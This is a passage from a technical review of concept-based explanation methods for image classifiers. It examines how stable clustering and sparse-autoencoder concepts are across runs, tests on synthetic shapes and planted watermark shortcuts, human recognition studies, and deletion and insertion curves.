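Suppose one run splits six positions into two groups of three, and the next run moves one position to the other group. Of the 15 pairs of positions, the first map groups 6 together and the second groups 7, with 4 pairs grouped together in both. Random groups of these sizes would share 2.8 pairs on average ($6 \times 7 / 15$), so the index is $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8)$, or 0.32, where 6.5 is the mean of 6 and 7. The two maps treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike, but random groups of these sizes would treat about half of the pairs alike.

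The four-position map from the section on clustering shows how much the settings can matter. K-means reached two results from different starting centres, and the index between them is 0, although their total squared distances are nearly equal. The left-and-right map from the raw vectors and the top-and-bottom map from the normalised vectors have an index of −0.5, because each map separates every pair that the other groups.

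### Random starts in NAVE

Boubekki and colleagues say they noticed no significant variance between runs of NAVE that differed only in their starting centres, but they give no agreement score or spread. They used k-means++, which tends to place the starting centres far apart and so avoids some of the worst results. In their conclusion, however, they name k-means as the method's primary limitation, partly because its random start introduces some variability.

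The person's silhouette is visible in the average of 20 ImageNet maps, and it would probably have blurred if the boundaries had moved a lot between runs. This is some evidence that the maps are stable, but it comes from a single photograph. The object-location scores are even weaker evidence, because four of the five segments could change completely without affecting the scores.

The bird clusters don't have this problem because they came from hierarchical clustering, which gives the same result on every run. Being repeatable doesn't make the result better, though. On the four-position map, the algorithm would return the worse split every time.

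### How many clusters?

Boubekki and colleagues repeated their object-location test with three, five and seven clusters. The table gives the percentage of successes for three of their encoders.

| Encoder | VOC07: 3 | VOC07: 5 | VOC07: 7 | COCO20k: 3 | COCO20k: 5 | COCO20k: 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, ImageNet labels | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| Small transformer, DINOv2 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
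| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 53.2 | 52.1 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 57.3 | 60.0 |

All three encoders did best with seven clusters on COCO20k, but with three or five on VOC07. The number of clusters can also change which network looks better. On VOC07, DINOv2 leads the transformer trained on labels with three clusters but trails it with five or seven. Boubekki and colleagues chose five as the best number overall, but they needed labelled boxes to do so, and most users of such a method won't have any.

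#### A fixed number

The simplest rule is to use the same number everywhere. Kumar and Ahuja (*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, 2026) object, as Grobrügge and colleagues did, that such numbers are arbitrary. They cite the 10 concepts of ICE, a method based on non-negative factorisation, and the 25 of CRAFT. One advantage of a fixed number is that nobody can tune it to make the map look right.

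#### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For position $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster. Let $b_i$ be the average distance to the members of another cluster, taking whichever cluster makes this smallest. The position's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} .$$

A score near 1 means the position is far from every other cluster, and a negative score means it is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. Zhang and colleagues use this score to choose the number of clusters for each image.

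The rule favours wide gaps over narrow ones. Suppose a layer has one channel, with values of 0 and 1 on a bird's head, 3 and 4 on its body, and 20 and 21 on the sky. Grouping the values into bird and sky gives an average score of 0.90, while grouping them into head, body and sky gives 0.75. The rule therefore merges the head with the body, even though a clear gap separates them. It also can't select a single cluster, because $b_i$ requires at least two.

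#### The average number of segments

HU-MCD sets the number of concepts to the average number of SAM segments per image. This rule needs no labels and gives the same number on every run if the masks stay the same. But the number also depends on the minimum mask size. If Grobrügge and colleagues had lowered that from 1 to 0.5 per cent of the image, they would probably have got more concepts from the same network.

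#### Faithfulness to the output

Kumar and Ahuja propose adding concepts until the explanation stops getting better at reproducing the network's output. They stop there because people can hold only a few items in mind at once. They tried this on a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, using a score explained in a later section.

Only HU-MCD and its predecessor MCD improved steadily as concepts were added and then levelled off, which gives a natural stopping point. Extra concepts helped little or made the explanation worse with ICE, CRAFT and two other methods. A sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The rule therefore gives no clear answer for most of the methods tested.

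Unlike the silhouette score, this rule ties the number of clusters to the network's output, so it misses any distinction that the output doesn't depend on. A network might represent calm and wavy water differently without using the difference to recognise a ship, and NAVE is meant to show such distinctions. Kumar and Ahuja also applied the rule only to the final layer, where the step from the hidden representation to the class scores is linear.

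Whichever rule one uses, it helps to repeat the clustering with slightly more and fewer clusters. If cluster 8 still covers heads when there are nine or eleven clusters instead of ten, its name doesn't depend on the choice of ten.

### Other layers and other photographs

When Zhang and colleagues used only some of Stable Diffusion's attention layers, the maps matched labelled objects best with the last six. The score was 0.76 for the middle six and 0.66 for the first four. Raising the maximum random noise added to the images from 250 to 999 steps lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.69. These scores compare each map with labels, not with other maps, so two sets of layers could score the same and still produce different boundaries.

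The adjusted Rand index can compare two cluster maps directly if they cover the same positions. If one layer has a coarser grid, its map can be resampled to the finer grid by giving each fine position the cluster number of the nearest coarse position.

To test how the choice of photographs affects the clusters, one can split the photographs in half, cluster each half separately, and use each set of centres to assign the vectors of a third group of photographs. The index between the two maps shows how much the clusters depend on the sample. All the photographs have to come from the same population, because photographs of hummingbirds and photographs of owls could reasonably produce different clusters.

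### Matching clusters between runs

The adjusted Rand index gives one number for the whole map, so it doesn't show whether a single cluster, such as cluster 8, reappears in another run. Checking this requires matching the clusters between runs before naming them. If people name them first, they may give the name "head" to two clusters that have little in common.

If both runs used the same layer of the same network, you can compare the cluster centres by cosine similarity. The channels of different networks don't correspond, so for those you have to compare which positions the clusters cover in the same photographs.

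Suppose one run produces centres A and B, and another produces X and Y. A has a similarity of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has 0.7 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing the most similar centres first matches A with X (0.9) and leaves B with Y (0.1). Hungarian matching maximises total similarity, so it pairs A with Y (0.8) and B with X (0.7). A third option lets several clusters match the same partner, which can reveal that one run split a cluster the other kept whole.

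Most pairing rules give everything a partner, so researchers also set a minimum similarity, often 0.7 for autoencoder patterns. An autoencoder has one vector for detecting each pattern and another for rebuilding the activations from it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a pattern counts as shared only if both vectors give the same pairing, each with a similarity above 0.7.

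Matched clusters should also be active in the same places. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this for autoencoders trained on a small language model in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. In the two sparser settings they tested, matched patterns had a median correlation of 0.90 across words, while a pattern and its second-best match had at most 0.03. When they randomly rotated one set of patterns as a control, no pair reached the similarity threshold of 0.7, so a similarity above that is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space of several hundred dimensions.

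### An early study of concept vectors

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, studied vectors learned from labelled examples, such as those in TCAV. They used three object detectors and three classifiers. The concepts were heads, legs and torsos for the detectors, and stripes, zigzags and dots for the classifiers. For each concept they had 100 examples, trained on 80, tested on 20, and repeated the training 15 times from different starting conditions. They defined stability as

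$$\text{stability} = \overline{\cos} \times \overline{F_1},$$

the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs, multiplied by their average F1 score at telling the concept from the others.

They compared vectors of three shapes. The first kept one value per channel, averaged over all positions. The second kept one value per position, averaged over all channels, and the third kept every value. The table gives the results for the last layer they studied in ResNet-50. The last F1 score follows from the other two numbers in its row.

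| Shape of vector | Similarity between runs | F1 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per channel | 0.869 | 0.960 | 0.834 |
| One value per position | 0.976 | 0.423 | 0.413 |
| All values | 0.648 | 0.97 | 0.626 |

The vectors with one value per position were almost identical in every run but did badly at recognising the concept. They were the worst of the three kinds, so similarity between runs is not enough to choose among them. The full vectors changed much more between runs, yet they recognised the concept about as well as any. The full grid has far more numbers than there were examples, so many different vectors can separate the same pictures.

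Vectors with one value per channel were the most stable overall, scoring between 0.876 and 0.915 in each network's best layer. Stability still varied by layer. In ResNet-50, it rose from 0.647 in the first layer studied to 0.900 in the fifth, then fell to 0.834 in the last. Using more examples also improved stability, but the gain beyond 40 to 60 was usually small. These results come from labelled training, where the examples define what each run should find, so unsupervised clusters may well be less stable.

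### Do autoencoder patterns come back?

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose asked the same question about sparse autoencoders, which receive no labels. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 patterns on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model. Runs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30 per cent of the patterns. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such patterns are a useful way to break down the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

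Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a similar problem in vision. They ran each method four times on the same data and calculated

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the patterns from two runs and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. An autoencoder on DINOv2 that keeps only the strongest few patterns for each token (a TopK autoencoder) scored about 0.5. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the data had a similar effect. Older ways of finding patterns reconstructed the activations less accurately but were more stable.

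Fel and colleagues take an average similarity of 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the patterns return and half are new. The average would also be 0.5 if every pattern had a match with a similarity of 0.5, so the distribution matters too. In their example, the second most important pattern for the class "rabbit" in one run had a best match in another run with a similarity of only 0.58.

To fix this, they build every pattern as a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A slightly relaxed version was about as stable as the older methods and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The restriction keeps patterns close to the data, but it could still allow a pattern that averages birds and branches on every run.

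#### Settings that change the answer

Lim and colleagues found that stability depends strongly on how many patterns an autoencoder may use at once. They trained three autoencoders at each setting and called a pattern stable if it had a match in both of the other autoencoders. With 64 active patterns per token, 64 per cent were stable. The share fell to 56 per cent with 128 and to 3 per cent with 256. Most patterns at 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. Longer training made more patterns stable at 64 and 128. All the runs received the data in the same order, which probably made their patterns easier to match.

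Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity of a pattern to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Crowded patterns returned more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A simple classifier using six such measurements ranked a stable pattern above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time. Whether this works for vision networks is unknown.

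#### The same space with different patterns

A pattern found in one run may have no match in another even when both runs capture the same information. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

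Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in GPT-2, an older language model. They trained 96 autoencoders and counted how often each pattern from one run came back in the other 95. On average, a pattern came back in about 75 per cent of them, but few patterns were close to that average. Many returned in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Together, though, the patterns in the smaller group covered much the same subspace each time.

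Each unstable pattern also mattered less. Removing the unstable patterns damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because stable patterns are active more often. For a vision network, it therefore seems worth comparing the subspaces of two runs before concluding that the network has no consistent representation of heads.

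### Different maps, and maps that repeat an error

Two maps can also differ because they divide the image at different scales. If the same six positions form two groups of three, and a second map splits each group into two and one, the adjusted Rand index is 0.38, hardly better than the 0.32 for the map with one position moved. But all the pairs grouped in the finer map were already together in the coarser one, so the finer map may simply have divided a bird into a head and a body. In the map with one position moved, only 4 of the 7 grouped pairs were together before. The share of pairs that were already together therefore helps to distinguish a finer division from a conflicting one.

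If the network changes, a different map may be correct. Boubekki and colleagues trained ResNet-50s in four ways to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. With varied (augmented) training images and no watermarks, the map separated the lungs and divided them into upper and lower parts. With a watermark on every healthy image and no augmentation, the map showed the watermark and the area below the lungs but hardly any other anatomy. This difference may well reflect what the second network failed to learn. Several clusterings of each network would strengthen the comparison by showing how much the maps differ when only the random start changes.

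Runs can agree for a trivial reason, such as the position information that led k-means to divide a picture of a uniform alloy into rings or bands. DINOv2 produces the same tokens each time it processes that picture, so k-means could easily find the same rings from new starting centres, with an adjusted Rand index close to 1.

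## Do the methods recover the right answer where it is known?

Two runs can agree on a wrong map, and with ordinary photographs researchers have no known answer for what the network's vectors encode. They therefore make images in which they choose what determines the label, train a network on them, and test whether a method finds it. This is the strongest check on a claim about what the vectors encode, because a cluster for the wrong shape counts as an error however convincing it looks.

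### Labels that depend on chosen shapes

To build such a collection, one lists some simple shapes and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it appears in a picture. The label depends on only some of the shapes, with a rule such as "yes if the picture contains a cross or a circle". Colours and positions are random, so they are unrelated to the label. The program that draws the picture can also save a mask for every shape.

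The coin tosses have to be independent, because if triangles always came with crosses, a network could learn either one and get every label right. In the synthetic scenes of *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), each place holds a triangle or a square, and the shape on the left is independent of the shape on the right. But a place without a square must hold a triangle, so a network can label both shapes correctly by detecting only squares.

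Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Their pictures contained up to 15 shapes, each present with a probability of one half. Every picture had 15 yes-or-no labels, which all depended on the same five shapes. The researchers took five concepts from each of five methods. For each concept, participants saw the ten closest pieces of image and chose the shape the pieces had in common. There were 20 participants, and eight of them judged each method.

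| Method | Relevant shapes found (out of 5) | Answers that matched the most common answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE with image patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Yeh and colleagues' method had an advantage because it trains its concept vectors to preserve the network's predictions, which favors shapes that affect the labels. K-means and PCA find patterns in the activations whether or not they affect the labels, and ten of the 15 shapes did not. If the activations distinguish one of those ten shapes, a k-means group for it describes them correctly but still counts as a miss. The table is therefore good evidence of how well a method finds what affects the output, but weaker evidence of how well it describes the activations.

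One concept can also cover several shapes. The concepts in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) usually did this on a synthetic dataset, so they scored comparatively low on purity. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a single vector that responds to both crosses and circles is enough to apply the rule "a cross or a circle".

### Overlapping shapes and combined rules

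Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, made the task harder. Their Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB) imitates photographs of skin lesions. A large shape on a black background stands for the lesion, and small, partly transparent shapes on top of it stand for signs of disease. A picture belongs to class 1 if it contains one of these combinations:

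- a hexagon and a star
- an ellipse and a star
- a triangle, an ellipse and a "starmarker"

Class 2 has three combinations of its own, including a star with a tripod and a pentagon with a tripod. Crosses and lines appear at random, regardless of class.

Lucieri and colleagues used labelled pictures rather than clustering to train a linear classifier for each small shape on a network's last pooling layer. They then moved a black patch across each test picture and recorded how the classifier's score changed. The test therefore shows how well one can locate a concept that already has a name, but not whether an unsupervised method would have found it.

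In the best of three networks, the maps covered 68 per cent of the true area on average, and more than 80 per cent for most of the shapes that determine the class. Their average IoU was only 26 per cent, partly because each mask is the smallest circle around a shape. A map that traced an equilateral triangle perfectly would have an IoU of 41 per cent. The maps also mark 2 per cent of the picture, whatever the size of the shape.

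Lucieri and colleagues' maps located the shapes more accurately in more complex networks, but their classifiers recognised the concepts best in VGG16, the simplest network (85.7 per cent), and worst in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex (72.8 per cent). The researchers conclude from the maps that more complex networks represent the concepts better, but good localisation evidently doesn't have to go with good recognition.

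The rules also allow shortcuts. A star and a tripod together mean class 2, so a class 1 picture with a star can't contain a tripod. The presence of a tripod is therefore strong evidence for class 2 by itself, and a network could add up such clues from single shapes without checking for a combination. The networks classified between 93.5 and 97.5 per cent of test pictures correctly, but we can't tell from this accuracy which strategy they used.

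Lucieri and colleagues applied the same method to photographs of faces, using a network trained to tell men from women. The map for "sideburns" picked out beards in general and never sideburns, and the maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely differed. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network learned a general representation of facial hair because its task didn't require finer distinctions. The researchers judged these maps by eye because the photographs had no masks.

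### Letters with an irrelevant plus sign

In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) introduced the method of that name and compared it with two other unsupervised methods, ACE and Yeh and colleagues' method, which they call ConceptShap. They used six collections of drawn characters and trained five kinds of convolutional network with 20 random seeds. In one collection, every picture contains either an "A" or a "B", which determines its class, and a "+", which is irrelevant.

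To match clusters with characters automatically, they measure how far apart the two masks are. If $p$ is the set of pixels in a character and $c$ the set in a cluster, the distance in one picture is

$$\sum_{x \in p} \min_{y \in c} \lVert x-y \rVert + \sum_{y \in c} \min_{x \in p} \lVert x-y \rVert ,$$

and they average this over all pictures. They prefer it to IoU because activations can drift away from the object as they pass through the layers, so a cluster may surround a letter without covering it. Suppose a letter fills cells 3 to 5 of a single row. A cluster on cells 5 to 7 has a distance of 6 and an IoU of 0.2. A cluster on cells 2 and 6, one on each side of the letter, also has a distance of 6, but its IoU is 0. The distance treats the two clusters as equally good, which is reasonable for matching clusters to letters but tells us little about how precise the outline is.

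A cluster counts as aligned if the nearest character is relevant to the class and the distance is below a threshold. Each method also gives its clusters an importance $I$, and the second score checks whether the aligned clusters received more of it:

$$\text{importance correctness} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{aligned}} |I| - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unaligned}} |I|}{\max |I|} .$$

If "A" and "B" have importances of 0.8 and 1, and the "+" and the background have 0.1 each, the score is 0.8.

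ECLAD and ACE located the relevant characters about equally well across the experiments, and both did better than ConceptShap. ACE did better on features with sharp edges, which suit its superpixels. ECLAD had the highest importance correctness for most combinations of network and collection. Posada-Moreno and colleagues designed both ECLAD and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. An untrained network would also be a useful control, since colour alone separates a red letter from a grey background.

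The results for a single ResNet-34 show that it can be hard to tell what the right answer is. ECLAD found clusters for "A", "B" and "+". ACE found "B" and "+" but not "A", and ConceptShap found "B" twice and neither of the others. Posada-Moreno and colleagues count the missing "A" as a failure, but a network can tell the classes apart just by looking for a "B". They single out two of ECLAD's clusters as important, including the one for "B" but not the one for "A". These results would all make sense if the network mainly looked for "B".

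In that case an accurate method would get a lower score. With an importance of 0 for "A" and the other values unchanged, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes the network learned the intended features. They use simple pictures and many training runs to make this more likely, but the network could learn the same shortcut in every run.

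### Newer tests on time series

More recent tests have applied the same idea to time series, sequences of measurements such as a sensor's readings. In one collection from *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025), sequences in one class contain a pattern and sequences in the other contain only background. The test counts uninterrupted background as a second relevant feature, since the network might rely on that instead of the pattern. A method is therefore not penalized for identifying this obvious alternative, but the designers have to think of each alternative in advance.

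*CENDRe* (2026) compared several methods on nine synthetic collections of this kind. ECLAD-ts, the version of ECLAD for time series, had the highest location score on all nine, averaging 0.74. Its number of clusters was the one that gave the best location score. It came last on importance, with 0.56, while the best version of CENDRe scored 0.86. The importance score uses a signal computed from the model at each time step. *CENDRe* attributes the difference to ECLAD-ts's broad masks, which covered the true pattern but didn't follow that signal.

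### Planted shortcuts

Drawn shapes are much simpler than photographs. To test a method on real images, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training set, which is one artificial clue such as a watermark on every image of one class. They then check whether a map of the trained network shows the watermark.

Boubekki and colleagues tried this with NAVE on their chest X-rays. They copied a collection of images from one hospital and put a small black box at a random position on every healthy X-ray in the copy. They trained two ResNet-50s on each version of the collection, one with augmentation and one without. For each of the four networks, they clustered the activations of the last two blocks over 200 images into ten groups. They then compared the maps of two healthy X-rays, each with and without a box.

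The map mentioned in the last section, which showed the box and hardly any anatomy, came from the network trained with boxes but without augmentation. But a box over a lung also changed the maps of networks that had never seen a box in training, and the change was larger for the one trained with augmentation. A box near the liver left their maps unchanged. These networks can't have learned that a box means "healthy", so a change in the map isn't evidence of a shortcut. The box may have hidden part of the lung.

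The network trained with both boxes and augmentation had the opposite problem. Adding a box had little effect on its maps, even though the box predicted the class in its training images too. Boubekki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a network always detects a watermark that it can use as a shortcut. We can't tell from two X-rays judged by eye whether this network detected the box and the map mostly failed to show it, or whether augmentation made the network rely on the lungs.

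### Checking what the network learned

We know from how the data were made which clues were available, but not which ones the network used. We can find out by testing it on images in which the clues point to different answers. The table shows how two imaginary networks would answer, one that uses only the lungs and one that uses only whether the box is present.

| X-ray | In the training set? | Answer from the lungs | Answer from the box |
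|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with box | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Pneumonia, no box | Yes | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Healthy, no box | No | Healthy | Pneumonia |
| Pneumonia, with box | No | Pneumonia | Healthy |

The two networks give the same answer on every kind of image in the training set, so ordinary test accuracy can't distinguish them, but they always give different answers on the altered images. If a real network gets 98 per cent of ordinary test images right but labels most healthy X-rays "pneumonia" once the box is gone, it relies on the box. If its accuracy hardly changes, it doesn't rely on the box. A partial fall suggests that it uses both clues.

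Boubekki and colleagues report no accuracies on altered images, so their experiment doesn't confirm whether the networks rely on the planted box. Those accuracies would make it possible to check whether NAVE's maps differ between networks that rely on the box and networks that ignore it. A more demanding test would train networks with the box on 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the healthy images. The networks would then probably rely on the box to different degrees, and any score computed from the maps should rise with that reliance, as measured by accuracy on altered images.

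The same approach works for drawn shapes. Testing the ResNet-34 on pictures with both letters, or with neither, would show whether its output depends only on the presence of "B". If so, it would output "B" when both letters are present and "A" when neither is.

Altering images shows which clues affect a network's output, but the network may also represent a shape that doesn't affect its output. So showing that a cluster encodes "A" requires testing the hidden layer too. One could replace the "A" with other red shapes of the same size and check whether their vectors stay in the cluster. If they do, "red shape" is a better name for the cluster. Swapping the backgrounds of photographs applies similar reasoning to real objects, but the designer controls far fewer of the possible clues.

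### What people recognise in the groups

Many researchers instead ask people whether the groups make sense. Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants an intruder test for ACE, in which each question showed five images from one concept and one that didn't belong, and the participants had to pick out the intruder. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's groups and 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand, where guessing would give 17 per cent. The difference is only 0.3 of a question out of 15, and both scores are close to the maximum, so the test can't show that ACE's groups are better than the hand-labelled ones.

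In a second test, 30 participants saw four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They also described their choice in one word. On average, about 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent used one of the two most common. For one concept, 19 people wrote "person" or "human" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Participants easily saw that the segments belonged together, but these words describe different content.

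Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task in their study of HU-MCD. They showed 41 participants an image with one region highlighted, along with five groups of segments from the same class, and asked which group the region belonged to. Participants also marked the groups they could recognise and described each in one or two words. Each person answered five questions per method, so each method's accuracy is based on 205 answers.

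| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable groups | Recognisable, with a distinct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Grobrügge and colleagues put chance accuracy at about 20 per cent and excluded anyone who scored below it, which may have raised the accuracies slightly. MCD's groups were often recognisable, but people confused them because they looked so similar. ACE's accuracy was almost perfect in the intruder test but less than half here. The main difficulty is probably telling apart groups within one class, so a high score in one study is weak evidence for a method unless we know how similar the alternatives were.

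HU-MCD's large lead is good evidence that people understand its groups better. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to SAM's training on human-annotated masks. If they are right, we learn less about ResNet-50 from the result. Repeating the study with groups from an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much the trained network contributed.

These tests of coherence do not require participants to predict what the network will do, and they do not change the network or its input. One of HU-MCD's groups for the class "tailed frog" shows human hands, presumably because people hold the frogs in many of the photographs. Participants could recognise the hands even if ResNet-50 did not rely on them.

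Yeh and colleagues' test, in which the relevant shapes were known, shows that people can agree about what they see in a concept even when the method hasn't recovered the right answer. With ACE's superpixel groups, people gave the most common answer for 4.75 of the five concepts on average, but found only 2.75 of the five shapes that determined the labels. Nearly half the time, they named a shape that didn't determine the labels or repeated one they had already found.

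## What does removing a region or a concept show?

One of the concepts HU-MCD found for the class "tailed frog" was human hands. To test whether ResNet-50 relies on the hands, an investigator has to remove them and check whether the network's output changes. Erasing them from the photograph tests whether those pixels matter to the network, while removing the hand pattern from a hidden layer tests whether that particular encoding matters. The second method is therefore a more direct test of whether the network uses the encoding. Most published tests erase pixels because that works on any network.

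### Deletion and insertion curves

A method ranks the regions of an image by importance. The investigator covers them with grey, starting with the most important, and records the probability of the class after each step. Plotting these probabilities against the amount covered gives a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts with an entirely grey image and restores the regions in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

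The area under the curve turns it into a single number. If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $f_c$ the probability of the class and $t_k$ the share removed so far, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (t_k - t_{k-1})\,\frac{f_c(x_{k-1}) + f_c(x_k)}{2} .$$

A low area under the curve is good for deletion, and a high one is good for insertion. Many studies plot accuracy over a set of images instead of the probability for one image.

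The result depends on how one measures the share removed. Suppose a photograph of a hummingbird has four regions: the head (10 per cent of the pixels), the body (20), a branch (10) and the sky (60). The table compares two orders of removal.

| Order of removal | Probability at the start and after each step | Area, counting regions | Area, counting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, branch, sky | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
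| Sky, body, head, branch | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

If every region counts as one step, starting with the sky scores better than starting with the head, because the sky covers more than half of the picture. Starting with the head scores much better if each step is measured by its share of the pixels.

Deletion and insertion can also give different results for the same region. Suppose a network classifies an image as "police van" whenever either the police logo or the blue lights are visible. Deleting the logo changes nothing, because the lights are still there, but restoring only the logo after both are deleted brings the classification back. A flat deletion curve is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a region, since another region may be enough to produce the same output. If the network needs both the logo and the lights, deleting the logo changes the classification,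 and restoring only the logo after both are deleted doesn't bring it back.

### ACE's five most important concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied both tests to ACE, looking for the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to answer correctly and the smallest set whose removal makes the answer wrong. They took 1,000 ImageNet validation images from their 100 classes, segmented each at several resolutions, and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled. Then they added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores.

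The top five concepts were enough to restore about 80 per cent of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Deletion is a useful check on TCAV because it measures the network's actual outputs, while TCAV only uses gradients to estimate the effect of a small change in the activations.

Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the results for a random order and for the reverse order. These controls match the number of concepts removed but not the area removed. A segment from ACE's coarsest division fills about 7 per cent of the photograph, so five concepts with one such segment each could cover about a third of it, and concepts with several segments could cover more. If the concepts with high scores tend to be large pieces of the object, some of the damage comes from their size.

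Ghorbani and colleagues also made 100 stitched images for each class by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random on a blank image. Inception-V3 correctly classified more than 80 per cent of these images for 20 classes, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. With 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1 per cent. (The paper gives 0.001 per cent, which is probably the fraction 0.001 with a percentage sign added by mistake.) Pieces of zebra skin, king snake pattern or basketball jersey were enough for a correct classification, without the shape of the animal or player.

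The stitched images look like nothing in the training set, but this is a smaller problem here than in deletion experiments. A strange image can easily make a network fail, so a wrong answer after deletion may not mean that the deleted concept mattered. It's much harder to see why strangeness would lead the network to the right one of 1,000 classes. The experiment lacks a comparison with images stitched from randomly chosen segments of the same class. Any four pieces of a zebra might do as well as the four concepts that ACE ranked highest. Success on stitched images also doesn't show that the network ignores shape in ordinary photographs, where shape is available too.

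### HU-MCD against ACE and MCD

Grobrügge and colleagues ran concept deletion and insertion on 500 validation images, 50 from each of their ten classes. They segmented each image with SAM and assigned the segments to concepts, leaving out any that fitted none of the concepts well. For each image, they ranked the concepts by how much their segments contributed to the class score. They then plotted accuracy against the share of pixels covered.

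HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in both tests. Insertion was harder for all three methods because it starts with nothing visible, and ACE's performance there was close to random. MCD came closer to HU-MCD and sometimes matched it.

ACE's poor result may have more to do with its ranking than with its concepts. ACE ranks concepts by their TCAV scores for a whole class, so the order is the same for every photograph in that class, while HU-MCD ranks concepts separately for each photograph. A photograph of a police van from behind, for example, may not show the logo that ranks first for the class. Ranking ACE's concepts by their contribution to each image would test whether the ranking or the concepts are at fault.

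SAM gives HU-MCD another advantage. Its masks follow the edges of objects, so covering a bird takes few pixels, whereas the cells of MCD's grid include some of the background. Tight masks therefore improve a curve plotted against pixels, whatever the network has learned. One could measure this effect by removing SAM's segments in order of size, or in the order given by an untrained ResNet-50, and comparing the curves.

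The test also provides little evidence about the frog photographs, because Grobrügge and colleagues removed and restored only concepts that appeared in at least 75 per cent of the images, to keep the averages meaningful. A shortcut present in half of a class's photographs would not be tested. They suggest using the importance scores to investigate concepts such as the hands. Covering the hands in the photographs that contain them would check those scores directly.

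### What to put in the hole

Something has to replace the deleted pixels, and the network responds to the replacement too. Covering scattered squares of a photograph makes ResNets more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword", so it would probably make "hummingbird" less likely whatever the squares covered. The deletion curve combines this effect with the effect of losing the bird. Recording which class replaces "hummingbird" helps separate the two effects. If the prediction changes to "crossword", the squares are probably responsible, while a change to another small bird suggests that the missing region carried information about the species.

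Covered images are also unlike the training images. A network may behave erratically on a photograph that is 60 per cent grey, and its behaviour there may not reflect how it handles complete photographs. Retraining the network on partly grey images reduces this problem, but the results then apply to the retrained network rather than the original.

#### Inpainting

An inpainting algorithm fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings, such as more sky where the bird was. This removes the grey and most of the outline. However, Grobrügge and colleagues point out that the algorithm may restore what the investigator wanted to hide. If someone deletes the stripes on a zebra's flank, the algorithm may well paint them back because the neck and legs are still striped. The network's answer then stays the same, so the stripes wrongly look unimportant. Grobrügge and colleagues add that more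 powerful generative models can take a lot of computation to train.

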